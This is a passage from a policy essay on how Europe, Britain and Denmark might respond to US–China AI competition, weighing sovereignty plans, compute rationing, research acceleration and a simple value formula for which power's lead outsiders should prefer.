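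Access to European customers gives Europe faster leverage. Bradford says in the same podcast that many American technology giants earn 20 to 25 percent of their revenue in Europe. Sam Altman once suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU because of its rules, but withdrew the threat within days. Juijn expects this leverage to shrink, because companies that run short of compute could sell all of it elsewhere.

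### Europe 2031: more compute, or a loss of independence

On 11 June 2026, the day before the American cut-off, a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published an 18,000-word scenario called Europe 2031. It follows a fictional official at the European Commission who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously.

In the story, Germany and France try to make critical public services use only European AI. In 2027 an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware, and the organizations that had switched to weaker European defences are hit hardest. The United States and China then ban open-weight frontier models. By 2029 compute is so scarce that Washington rations it by country and halves what most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. The EU considers using its trade weapon, but the vote falls short. In 2031 the White House demands control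 of ASML, and Europe has to choose between becoming an American protectorate, siding with China and being isolated.

The group doesn't believe Europe can lead in large language models. Juijn says Europe should assume "by default" that it has lost that competition. They want Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI compute by 2031. American companies would build most of it and guarantee Europe access to frontier models in return. If enough of the world's AI ran on European soil, Washington and the companies would hesitate to cut Europe off. The group would also invest in robotics and industrial AI, and give workers a version of Denmark's "flexicurity", which combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment support and retraining.

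Their forecast puts the world total in 2031 at about 370 gigawatts, so 15 percent would be 55. About 21 are already planned. At €30 billion per gigawatt, the other 34 would cost

34 × €30 billion = about €1 trillion

or some €200 billion a year for five years, just over 1 percent of the EU's economy. American companies would pay for much of it, but Europe would have to provide land, power and probably tax breaks.

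Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, calculates that 55 gigawatts running continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024. Kaltheuner's main doubt is whether Europe would get what it paid for, since it would be running American models in American-owned data centers on terms it did not set. In the scenario itself, Washington halves Europe's compute by a routine executive decision, which suggests that Europe could not rely on American promises once they became inconvenient to keep.

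The events of June 2026 support this objection. Anthropic switched off its models everywhere, so the location of the data centers made no difference. The group could reply that 5 percent of the world's compute is too little to make Washington hesitate, and that 15 percent might be enough. It could also point out that a European government could take over a data center on its territory in an emergency and run open-weight models on the chips. But that would require good open-weight models, and in the scenario both superpowers have banned new ones.

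### Caudron: leave the frontier race and put AI to use

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the Belgian writer and consultant Caudron argues that Europe should stop chasing the frontier altogether. He says that others have defined the race, that Europe cannot win it, and that buying American chips and models to compete would only make Europe more dependent. European jurisdiction wouldn't solve this, he argues, because American law still applies to American companies abroad. He wants Europe to concentrate on getting useful AI into its companies and public services.

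Caudron compares frontier models to a Ferrari, which is useless for improving transport in Paris. A city needs good buses, cargo bikes and small electric cars. Similarly, most offices need a model that can summarize a letter, which last year's best model can do.

The history of earlier technologies gives him some support. Edoardo Campanella of Harvard notes in the Gulf Times that electricity took more than 20 years to overtake steam in American factories and almost 40 to become the undisputed source of power. Countries gained by rebuilding their factories around electric motors, whether or not they had invented the motors. Campanella wants governments to fund industry-specific skills rather than elite research laboratories, though he also wants Europe to keep some ambition to innovate.

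European firms have plenty of room to use AI more. In 2025, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used it, compared with 42 percent in Denmark. Suppose that every firm using a frontier model gains 10 units of output, and one using an older model gains 9. With adoption at the EU average and the best models, 100 firms gain

20 × 10 = 200 units

With adoption at the Danish level and older models, they gain

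42 × 9 = 378 units

The EU would do better with the first approach only if the older models were less than half as useful as the frontier ones (20 ÷ 42, or 48 percent). A country can do both, and better models may attract more users. But the example shows why Caudron's case holds up well for ordinary work even if he underestimates the frontier by a lot.

The argument is weak for defence. Caudron grants that some uses justify having the most advanced AI, as a police chase justifies owning a Ferrari, but considers them rare. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, writes that even a short lead can be an enormous advantage in cybersecurity, the armed forces, intelligence and financial markets, because an opponent is using AI too.

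Caudron also calls the fear of domination through AI nonsense, arguing that no superpower could use its most powerful AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order it depends on. That may be true of an all-out attack, but Washington withheld its best models from Europe for more than two weeks without causing such a collapse.

His plan also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish good models. If they stopped, Europe would have to rent American ones or train its own from an increasingly old base model.

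### Selective sovereignty

Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to use and replace essential technology without another country's permission. No country has it for every technology. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, an essay in Le Grand Continent, Bradford (2026) argues that Europe should seek it in selected areas. Bradford calls complete sovereignty an illusion but does not want Europe to resign itself to becoming a vassal.

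Bradford argued in a May article that Europe is unlikely to rival the United States or China in large language models, so it should concentrate on applications and encourage their use in industries where neither country has a built-in advantage. Europe is already strong in robotics and chipmaking machines. It can also shape AI made elsewhere, because developers sometimes apply European rules worldwide to avoid training a separate model for each market. Bradford admits that this influence depends on the EU enforcing the AI Act, which it is now loosening.

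*Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty* (Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad, 2026) describes sovereignty as the ability to make meaningful choices about the technologies a country relies on. By that standard, Europe needs a workable alternative wherever losing access to a technology would be dangerous, but it doesn't need to make everything itself. Patient records and the models that read scans would need one, but most office uses of AI would not.

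Selection is politically dangerous because France would probably choose Mistral, Germany its carmakers and the Netherlands ASML, and the EU could end up with 27 national lists and too little money for any of them. The Centre for European Reform's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* finds that the Commission's June 2026 plan focuses on reducing risk and does little to promote European strengths.

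| | Europe 2031 | Caudron | Bradford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Europe need frontier models? | Yes, across the economy | Rarely | It needs AI in use more than models of its own |
| What should it spend on? | Data centers, power, chips, robotics | Adoption in firms and public services | Applications and existing strengths |
| What would prove it wrong? | Cheap models stay nearly as good | Those without the best models fall far behind | Europe cannot agree on priorities, or loses ASML |

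### What evidence would decide

The three plans disagree mostly about how much a country loses by using a model that is some months old. Kaltheuner, citing Epoch AI, says the gap behind the frontier is now three to four months, down from one to two years in 2023 and 2024. If the gap stays that small, Europe 2031 asks for far too much. But Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as their developers lose access to foreign chips. If the best model Europeans could download were 18 months old by the end of 2027, Caudron's advice would look much riskier.

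A large difference between older and newer models on tests can be a small one at work, so a government could run an experiment to see how much a model's age matters. Danish hospitals could give half of their departments the newest American model and the other half an open-weight model from a year earlier, then compare the time staff saved and the errors they made. Security teams could do the same with simulated attacks. Europe 2031 would gain support if the older model did much worse in ordinary departments, while a large difference only in the security tests would favor a selective approach. The trial would cost very little next to a €30 billion data center, and ministers would learn more from it than from another scenario.

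The other important question is whether compute will become scarce enough for Washington to ration it. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies still use less than half of the world's AI compute, but expects their share to grow, perhaps greatly, within a few years. Early warnings would include rising prices and long waiting lists for European customers, or a new American rule that sorted countries into groups, as the Biden administration's did.

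Ministers have to decide before they know all of this. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement, and warns governments against betting heavily on any one of them. That is a good reason to prefer the selective approach for now, with more compute than Caudron would buy. Europe should own enough compute to run its essential services on open-weight models if Washington cuts it off. It can build more if the gap widens, provided it has already arranged the grid connections, which take the longest and cost far less than the chips.

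Europe should not spend heavily on trying to lead. It would probably fail, and if it came close, it would add another competitor to a race that already leaves companies too little time for safety. A smaller research effort is easier to defend. Juijn, who no longer expects Europe to catch up in language models, still supports work on new approaches such as world models, which learn how the physical environment behaves. If one of these approaches replaced today's language models, Europe's late start would matter less.

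### Where Britain fits

Britain is stronger in AI than most EU countries but has had no vote in the EU since 2020. It is home to DeepMind, which Google owns, and the AI Security Institute, which has tested more frontier models before release than any EU body. Its closeness to Washington did not get it an exemption in June 2026. It also depends on the United States for the missiles that carry its nuclear warheads, so it would find an open break with Washington even harder than Denmark would.

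Britain appears in all the plans for a wider partnership. Europe 2031 proposes including it in a small coalition led by the Netherlands, Germany and France, and Bradford names it first among the countries the EU should work with. Recent experience suggests the terms would be difficult to agree on. Britain rejoined the EU's research program in 2024, but talks on joining a €150 billion European defence fund collapsed in November 2025 over how much Britain should pay.

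A British minister therefore has less reason than a Danish one to want an EU lead, since Britain would have to live with decisions it had no say in. A joint laboratory modelled on CERN would suit Britain better. Britain helped to found CERN, and its vote there did not depend on EU membership.

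## Weigh the findings, with a worked example

Since Europe is unlikely to lead soon, a Danish minister mostly has to weigh an American lead against a Chinese one. American democracy has weakened, but it still restrains the government far more than anything restrains China's. The American government has threatened Danish territory, but the best American companies are more careful than any Chinese one. A simple formula can show which of these facts should change the minister's mind. But it would hardly matter who led if every country had much the same AI a few months later.

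### Anthropic's two scenarios and Ding's reply

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China will not match them until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for the technology. In the other, the United States has left loopholes in its controls, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic expects an early advantage to grow. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and its better models then help build their successors.

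The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied in his newsletter ChinAI. He had studied more than ten technologies used across the economy, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread. Much of the delay comes from reorganizing work. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up "AI slop" and had to shift their jobs to supervising AI agents. An army or a national economy would take far longer to make the same change. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, Ding argues, chip controls look worse, because China would have time to build a chip industry that nobody could cut off.

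Ding also thinks two scenarios are too few. China could keep pace in AI without spreading dictatorship abroad, just as an American-led internet failed to bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran. Another missing scenario is an American lead under a president whom voters and courts can no longer restrain. Anthropic assumes in both scenarios that the United States stays a democracy, and a Dane would want to check that assumption most.

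Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. That lends Ding some support, because a lead in models would then matter less than Anthropic suggests. But Ding doubts that China would adopt AI so quickly, since its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

### What faster AI research changes

Ding accepted that AI could break the historical pattern if it began to improve itself. One reader complained that he gave this possibility a single sentence and was otherwise dismissive of it, and the reader's case was stronger six months later.

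METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

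A faster pace can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead today, and that American companies now improve at twice the old pace while Chinese companies stay at the old pace. An American model released a year from now would be 7 + 24 = 31 months of old-pace progress beyond today's best Chinese model. Chinese companies would therefore need 31 months to match it, and would do so

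31 − 12 = 19 months after its release

With a speed-up of 1.4, the delay would be about 12 months. Both figures fall roughly within Anthropic's range, even without tighter chip controls.

But Chinese companies probably won't stay at the old pace. They can use AI in their own research, and some of their progress comes from American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China could achieve with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The more China relies on American inputs, the more an American speed-up would also speed up Chinese companies.

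Researchers also disagree about whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more doubtful in September, before METR's results came out. He told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that what the companies had published was not strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. Of the figures, he was most struck by OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding tool, which was doubling every month.

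METR's findings weaken Ding's case about how fast AI improves, but they provide little evidence about how fast hospitals, factories and armies will learn to use it. AI research can speed up quickly because a few thousand experts in a few companies can change how they work within weeks. Hackers can adapt quickly too. A Danish minister should therefore expect a lead to matter early in hacking and AI research, and much later in most of the economy.

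### Decisive advantage or gradual gains

A decisive advantage would let the leader dictate terms to everyone else. Gradual gains would make the leader richer and better armed, but other countries could still refuse its demands. Anthropic's paper describes a continuing contest in which the leader gains influence over the rules, and it rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line. It doesn't quite predict a decisive advantage.

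The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the brevity of that monopoly as a reason to doubt that an AI lead would be decisive. The monopoly also gave Washington less power over the Soviet Union than one might expect. In June 1948, while it still lasted, Stalin blockaded West Berlin and kept the blockade going for almost 11 months. Washington had only about 50 bombs and did not want another war, so its lead would have been decisive only if it had been willing to use them.

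A Lowy Institute commentary points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. During the Cold War, it mattered less which country had got the bomb second, third or fourth. A Dane who thinks Washington and Beijing are already in a fight to the death should therefore care more about who leads in AI than a Dane who sees a long rivalry.

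The essayist Gwern asks supporters of a race what they would do after winning it. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. It could use force to stop China from catching up, or it could let China catch up and lose its lead. Amodei's answer is to bargain while it is ahead, but China would have a reason to wait if it expected to have the same technology a year later.

China would also be hard to hold back, because so many of its companies can build good models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American companies at the frontier with dozens of capable Chinese ones. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage there depends on price as well as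 quality, and dozens of companies have to share China's scarce chips, but Washington could not keep China from the frontier by crippling one or two of them.

An AI that could still give its owner a decisive advantage would have to outweigh China's factories, minerals and nuclear weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone assumes that the United States would remain in control of something that powerful. This is a serious problem for the usual argument, because the leader's identity matters most if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, which is also when humans are most likely to lose control, whoever leads.

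People also mean different things by "losing to China". In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes a China that conquers other countries, one that other countries copy because of its wealth and prestige, and one that becomes too strong for anyone to overthrow its government. Only the first would directly threaten Denmark's independence, and Panickssery considers that fear unfounded. That view understates the danger to Taiwan, which China trains to invade. But it is a fair warning to Danes, because an argument that the United States needs to lead in order to change China's government doesn't show that Denmark is in danger.

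A lead of seven months, or even 19, would probably bring gradual gains. A decisive advantage is still possible, and in the wrong hands it would do enough damage to be worth planning for.

### What a leader is worth to an outsider

The value of leader *i* to someone in a third country can be written as

V = k × [a × R + (1 − a) × A]

- k is the chance that humans keep control of AI if *i* leads.
- a is the chance that the leader stays accountable, meaning that voters, courts or a parliament can still restrain and replace its government.
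- R is how well outsiders do if it stays accountable.
- A is how well they do if it does not.

Loss of control counts as 0, and the outcome under an accountable leader counts as 1. Suppose that k is 0.8 for both powers, and that an unaccountable leader of either country would be worth 0.4 to outsiders. Give the United States a 60 percent chance of staying accountable and China a 10 percent chance of becoming so:

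United States: 0.8 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.608

China: 0.8 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.368

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. With these numbers, the outsider should clearly hope that the United States leads.

The order can reverse. If the American chance of staying accountable falls to 30 percent, and an unaccountable America would be worth only 0.2 to outsiders, its value is

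0.8 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.352

which is slightly below China's 0.368. Changing only one of the two inputs would not have been enough:

| Value of an American lead | Unaccountable America worth 0.4 | Unaccountable America worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of staying accountable | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| 30% chance of staying accountable | 0.464 | 0.352 |

A Dane who has lost faith in American democracy therefore has a reason to prefer China only if they also believe that an American autocracy would treat outsiders worse than a Chinese one. If both autocracies were worth 0.2, China's value would fall to 0.224 and the United States would still be well ahead.

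Some Danes could reasonably believe it. A president who no longer answered to American voters and courts would have troops in Greenland and could cut off most of Denmark's cloud services, while Denmark already lives with an unaccountable government in Beijing. A Japanese minister would find it much harder to accept, because China claims islands that Japan governs. The same formula can therefore give Denmark and Japan different answers even if they agree on what happens inside the United States and China.

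### Which inputs the evidence constrains

The evidence is most informative about accountability. China scores 0.04 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, so a 10 percent chance is generous. The two-state model of democracy and autocracy gave the United States a 38 or 61 percent chance of being a democracy after 50 years, depending on how often democracies break down. Those results are close to the 30 and 60 percent used here, although the model's rates were also assumptions.

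R is 1 for the United States only because the scale uses an accountable leader as its baseline. American voters did not stop the invasion of Iraq or the order that cut off foreign users in June 2026, so a Dane may want a lower number. With the other inputs unchanged, though, R for an American lead would have to fall to 0.5 before China tied with it. A value that low would mean that an accountable America was hardly better for outsiders than an unaccountable one.

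The record abroad provides less evidence about A. It covers an unaccountable China only at its present level of power, without a large lead, and it doesn't cover an unaccountable America at all. The threats over Greenland are the best clue to how an unaccountable America might treat an ally, but American politics still restrained the president who made them.

The chance of keeping control, k, is the least certain input. The best American companies have an advantage in tests and disclosures, but nobody can convert it into a probability. For k alone to reverse the order, it would have to be below about 48 percent under an American leader and still 80 percent under a Chinese one. None of the evidence supports a difference that large in China's favor.

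k is not a fixed property of the technology either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) agrees that the risk can be reduced but thinks that making it very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an international agreement.

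If Lifland is right, 80 percent is too hopeful for either power. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much this matters. If full precautions took five years instead of ten months, a leader with Anthropic's maximum lead of 24 months and an enmity of 0.8 could afford only half of them:

(24 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5

Lowering k equally for both powers would shrink the difference between them but would not change their order. If k were 0.4 instead of 0.8, an American lead would be worth 0.304 and a Chinese one 0.184.

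### Why hoping for a lead does not justify helping

Suppose that the United States already has an 80 percent chance of leading and China has the other 20 percent. The outsider's expected value is then

0.80 × 0.608 + 0.20 × 0.368 = 0.5600

Now a group of allies helps the United States and raises its chance by two points:

0.82 × 0.608 + 0.18 × 0.368 = 0.5648

The allies have gained 0.0048. But their help may also make the race more dangerous. Since k multiplies everything else, the gain disappears if k falls to

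0.8 × 0.5600 ÷ 0.5648 = 0.793

A drop of about 0.7 percentage points in k, the chance of keeping control, whoever leads, cancels a two-point gain in the American chance of leading. The ratio is nearly the same for smaller gains, so each point added to the American chance is worth about a third of a point of k. The starting figure of 80 percent barely affects this ratio. The ratio matters because an ally probably can't add many points to a lead that is already likely, and Denmark alone would add far fewer than two.

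Help could lower k by giving American companies more money and computing power to move faster, or by convincing Beijing that the democracies had joined forces to defeat it. Some of the people it would speed up now say they are going too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must improve their models more slowly to give safety work time to keep up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd."

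Help could also raise k if it gave the leader more time and the leader used that time on safety. It would then bring two benefits and be easy to justify. But nobody can measure a change of 0.7 points in the chance of losing control of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar point about American safety rules, calling their effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If a minister can't tell whether help would make the world slightly better or slightly worse, a preference for an American lead isn't enough to justify it.

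The case for helping is weaker still if the lead brings only gradual gains. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a decisive advantage, and otherwise outsiders get 0.56 whichever power leads. The same two points are then worth only 0.0012, and a drop of less than 0.2 points in k would cancel that gain.

### Adding Europe

A jointly controlled European lead would probably score higher than either. If Europe had an 80 percent chance of staying accountable and the other inputs were the same, its value would be

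0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.704

A Danish minister can therefore rank Europe first, but Europe has only a small chance of leading. Suppose that a very expensive program raised it from nothing to 5 percent and reduced the American and Chinese chances in proportion, to 76 and 19 percent:

0.76 × 0.608 + 0.19 × 0.368 + 0.05 × 0.704 = 0.5672

This is 0.0072 more than without the program, and a fall of one percentage point in k would cancel the gain. In the race model, adding a third team of the same strength raised the chance of disaster by about six percentage points. A European team would be weaker and might add less danger, but if it added a sixth as much, or about one point, the bid would be a mistake even before counting its cost.

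The result depends on who would control the European model. If France alone controlled it and had the same 60 percent chance as the United States, its lead would be worth 0.608 and a Dane would gain much less by switching. The program would then improve on the original mix of American and Chinese chances only by taking a point from China's. European AI could still be worth paying for as protection against an American cut-off, even if Europe didn't lead.

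### Do the numbers give false precision?

The figure 0.608 looks like a measurement, but it comes from four guesses. A minister who hears "0.608 against 0.368" may remember the figures and forget where they came from. The third decimal is there so that readers can check the arithmetic, and "about 0.6 against about 0.4" is precise enough for a decision.

An argument made without numbers still relies on guesses. Someone who says that Denmark must back Washington because China is a dictatorship has already assumed that the United States will probably stay a democracy and that backing it won't make the race much more dangerous. The formula makes those assumptions explicit, so others can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds. Under most of the assumptions tried here, an American lead remains preferable, but the case for helping the United States can fail because of an effect too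 small to detect.

The formula has faults that better inputs would not fix. A government can be partly accountable, but the formula forces it into one category or the other. It also treats the inputs as independent, although a president who had escaped all restraint might also ignore safety warnings, so k and a could fall together. The value of 0 for loss of control is a moral judgment. Someone who thought permanent dictatorship was worse than human extinction would use a negative A and get very different results.

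### How many months apart

The formula compares a world that the United States leads with one that China leads. But a policy usually changes only how many months China lags behind the United States, as a commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* pointed out.

Outsiders then have to compare a world dominated by the United States with one in which two rivals have advanced AI. Rivalry can benefit smaller countries. In the 1950s India got help with steel plants from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain, partly because each side of the Cold War wanted its friendship. But the Cold War also killed millions of people in Korea and Vietnam. Suppose one outsider values a world with two AI powers at 0.56 and another, who likes having a choice of supplier, values it at 0.65. The chances of a decisive American advantage are again invented.

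| China's delay | Chance that the American lead is decisive | Value to the first outsider | Value to the second outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 0.562 | 0.648 |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.565 | 0.646 |
| 24 months | 40% | 0.579 | 0.633 |

Lengthening China's delay from three months to nine raises the value for the first outsider by only about 0.002 and lowers it for the second by about the same amount. One extra percentage point of k adds about 0.007 for the first outsider and 0.008 for the second. Six more months would therefore be worth much more to both if the United States used the time to make AI safer.

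Whether the United States could use its lead for safety depends on what China does in the meantime. Tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the current gap is a poor guide, because what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the Americans could use more of their lead for safety. If most Chinese progress is homegrown, a nine-month lead would be gone after American companies had paused for roughly nine months.

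## Choose what to support

A minister who hopes for an American lead still has to decide which agreements to sign and what to buy and fund. A democracy can align with the United States, buy from both the United States and China while staying able to switch, or move closer to China. It can also build AI jointly with other middle powers, meaning countries with real economic or military weight that are not superpowers, or press Washington and Beijing to limit the race. Most governments will combine several of these policies, some of which conflict with each other.

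### Align with the United States

The most direct way to align with the United States is to join Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centers and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France initially objected. An aligned government would also match American chip controls and invite American companies to build data centers on its territory.

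Some people outside Washington recommend this. Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, include alignment among four strategies for middle powers. Their publisher, Chatham House, cites the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American data center project Stargate, and calls its alignment a strategic choice rather than a surrender. But the Emirates had money and energy to offer, and a country with less to offer may get worse terms. Among American advocates, Cronin, in *How US can counter China's emerging tech trap*, wants Washington to help trusted partners build their own AI in ways that also strengthen American leadership.

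Countries that join Pax Silica may have to stay out of some other initiatives. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a rival Chinese organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a joint project between, say, Germany and Japan. Reuters could not establish whether the department sent the letter, so the draft is evidence of what some American officials want, not of what the government has decided.

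Aligning with Washington makes sense only if it treats aligned countries better than others. Japan and South Korea had already joined Pax Silica when the order of June 2026 cut off their citizens along with everyone else's. If Washington cut off its partners again, or again restored access for American organizations first, a government could conclude that it was getting no better treatment in return for aligning.

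### ITIF's case for a united West

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute partly funded by American technology companies, makes the case for alignment much more bluntly in *Brussels’ Strategic Choice*, written after the EU's summit with China in July 2025. It argues that Europe will never be a third power, because Europeans won't spend enough on defence and research or give up their cautious approach to regulation. In its view, China would therefore take over if the United States lost its lead, and Europeans who resent American leadership would like Chinese leadership far less. ITIF also blames President Trump, whose "indiscriminate protectionism" treats Europe like China, and thinks Europe should respond by calling for a Western alliance itself.

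The article's main evidence is a conversation over lunch in Beijing during the Obama years. A senior Communist Party official told the author that China worried about the United States and the EU acting together. The official said China was not afraid of competing with the United States alone, or worried about the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, because the other members would never agree.

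That is one remark from more than a decade ago, but chip controls support it. They hurt China far more because the Netherlands and Japan also imposed them.

George Papakonstantinou, a former Greek finance minister, draws the opposite conclusion from American behavior. In April 2025 he told Momtaz (2025), in *Taking the Pulse*, that the United States had become a "global predator" and that Europe now had to reduce its dependence on both the United States and China. Brookings warns that middle powers would be left with Washington's priorities if they dropped every independent project that might look anti-American.

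ITIF also writes that the United States has already lost its lead. That may or may not be true of manufacturing, but it is wrong about AI, where the United States is still ahead in both models and compute. A European cloud service would not give China that lead. An alliance also needs an American president who wants one, and Europe cannot ensure that. ITIF's argument is a good reason to maintain joint chip controls, but not to buy only American AI.

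Its best point also gives Europe bargaining power with Washington. If Beijing fears joint action more than anything else, European help is very valuable to Washington, and Europeans can ask for something in return.

### What allies could ask for in return for chip controls

Europe, Japan and South Korea make much of what the American chip industry depends on. Brookings lists lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers, chemicals and high-bandwidth memory. It advises against using any of them as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. But a government can ask for terms when it is asked to agree to something new, without threatening to cut off existing supplies. The MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China, would give both countries an occasion to ask. China bought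 roughly a third of the machines that ASML sold in 2025, so agreeing would cost the Dutch substantial revenue.

Guaranteed access to American models is the obvious thing to ask for, and it could take several forms.

| What allies could ask for | What it would have changed in June 2026 | Why Washington might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice before a cut-off | Users could have tested a replacement first | It may need to act within hours if a model is dangerous |
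| The same terms as American organizations | Allied security teams could have had Mythos 5 back on 26 June | It would have to trust allies to vet their own users |
| A sealed copy of the model in an allied country | Allies could have kept the model running | Spies might steal the parameters |
| Tests by allied institutes before release | Allies could have judged the jailbreak for themselves | Foreigners would learn early what American models can do |

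The second request looks the most realistic, because Washington would give up little by agreeing and could still withdraw a dangerous model from everyone. Allies could also ask American companies to use part of any lead to work on safety.

A president can break any of these promises, so breaking them should cost something. Suppose that allied chip controls are worth 10 points a year to Washington, and that cutting off its allies would gain it 15 points once. If the allies keep their controls whatever happens, Washington comes out 15 points ahead. If the controls lapse for two years after a cut-off, it loses

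2 × 10 − 15 = 5 points

and does better by keeping its word. The Dutch government could arrange this by making its restrictions expire each year unless it renews them.

The numbers are invented, and the real threat would be weaker. Washington can already restrict many of ASML's sales by itself. The Netherlands would also harm its own security by letting China have better machines, so Washington might not believe the threat. Annual renewal is still better than a permanent concession, which would leave the Dutch with nothing to withhold.

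Denmark has no company like ASML, but British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* suggests how such a country could bargain. It proposes that Britain use its researchers, its safety testing and its standing among middle powers so that Washington and the AI companies benefit from giving it access. It adds that Britain should be able to cope if it loses access, which is sensible, because a company that values British testers may still have to obey an American order to cut Britain off.

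### Buy from both powers and stay able to switch

American companies badly want foreign customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the contest with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) quotes him as part of an American effort to make countries choose between American and Chinese technology, but argues that many states have long dealt with two rival powers at once and that most have no obvious reason to choose yet. In *US China AI competition*, Hass (2025) similarly advises Southeast Asian governments against being seen as exclusively on one side, which he thinks would be dangerous as well as limiting.

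A democracy that buys from both can buy different amounts and different things from each. Like the hospitals of eastern Denmark, a ministry could rent American models and keep a Chinese open-weight one ready. The terms of the contracts are important. Chatham House recommends stricter purchasing rules, open software and interoperability, so that one company's products work with another's. A contract could require the supplier to hand over the ministry's data in a standard format, and the ministry could move one service to the fallback model for a day each year.

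This is the cheapest of the five policies. It requires some staff time and some machines that mostly sit idle, and in the hospital example the fallback was worth up to €1.6 million a year. But it has limits. Chatham House expects Europe to stay dependent on American cloud companies despite years of trying to build alternatives. The think tank is more hopeful about digital identity and payments, where India and Brazil built national systems for a fraction of what richer countries had spent.

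The policy depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish good models and on the US government tolerating their use. A failed drill would be the clearest sign of trouble. If the ministry promised to switch within two days and still had no working service after two weeks, it would not really have a second supplier.

### Move closer to China

A government could move closer to China by joining its AI organization, buying its robots and data center equipment, or relaxing controls on chipmaking machines. A few writers want Europe to take China's side outright, but most specialists oppose this. In April 2025, Momtaz asked seven specialists whether Europe should respond to Trump's tariffs by moving closer to China, and only Papakonstantinou clearly said yes.

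Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform gave an economic reason to doubt closer ties with China. The EU and China both sell more abroad than they buy, so when Americans buy less, both need other customers, and China is not a good one for Europe. Noah Barkin would accept closer ties only if China limited its exports and invested in European factories on European terms. Maaike Okano-Heijmans, of the Dutch research institute Clingendael, considered letting ASML sell China more of its deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its EUV machines. She thought this would please Beijing and warn Washington, but that it was risky and unlikely to slow China's drive to make its own.

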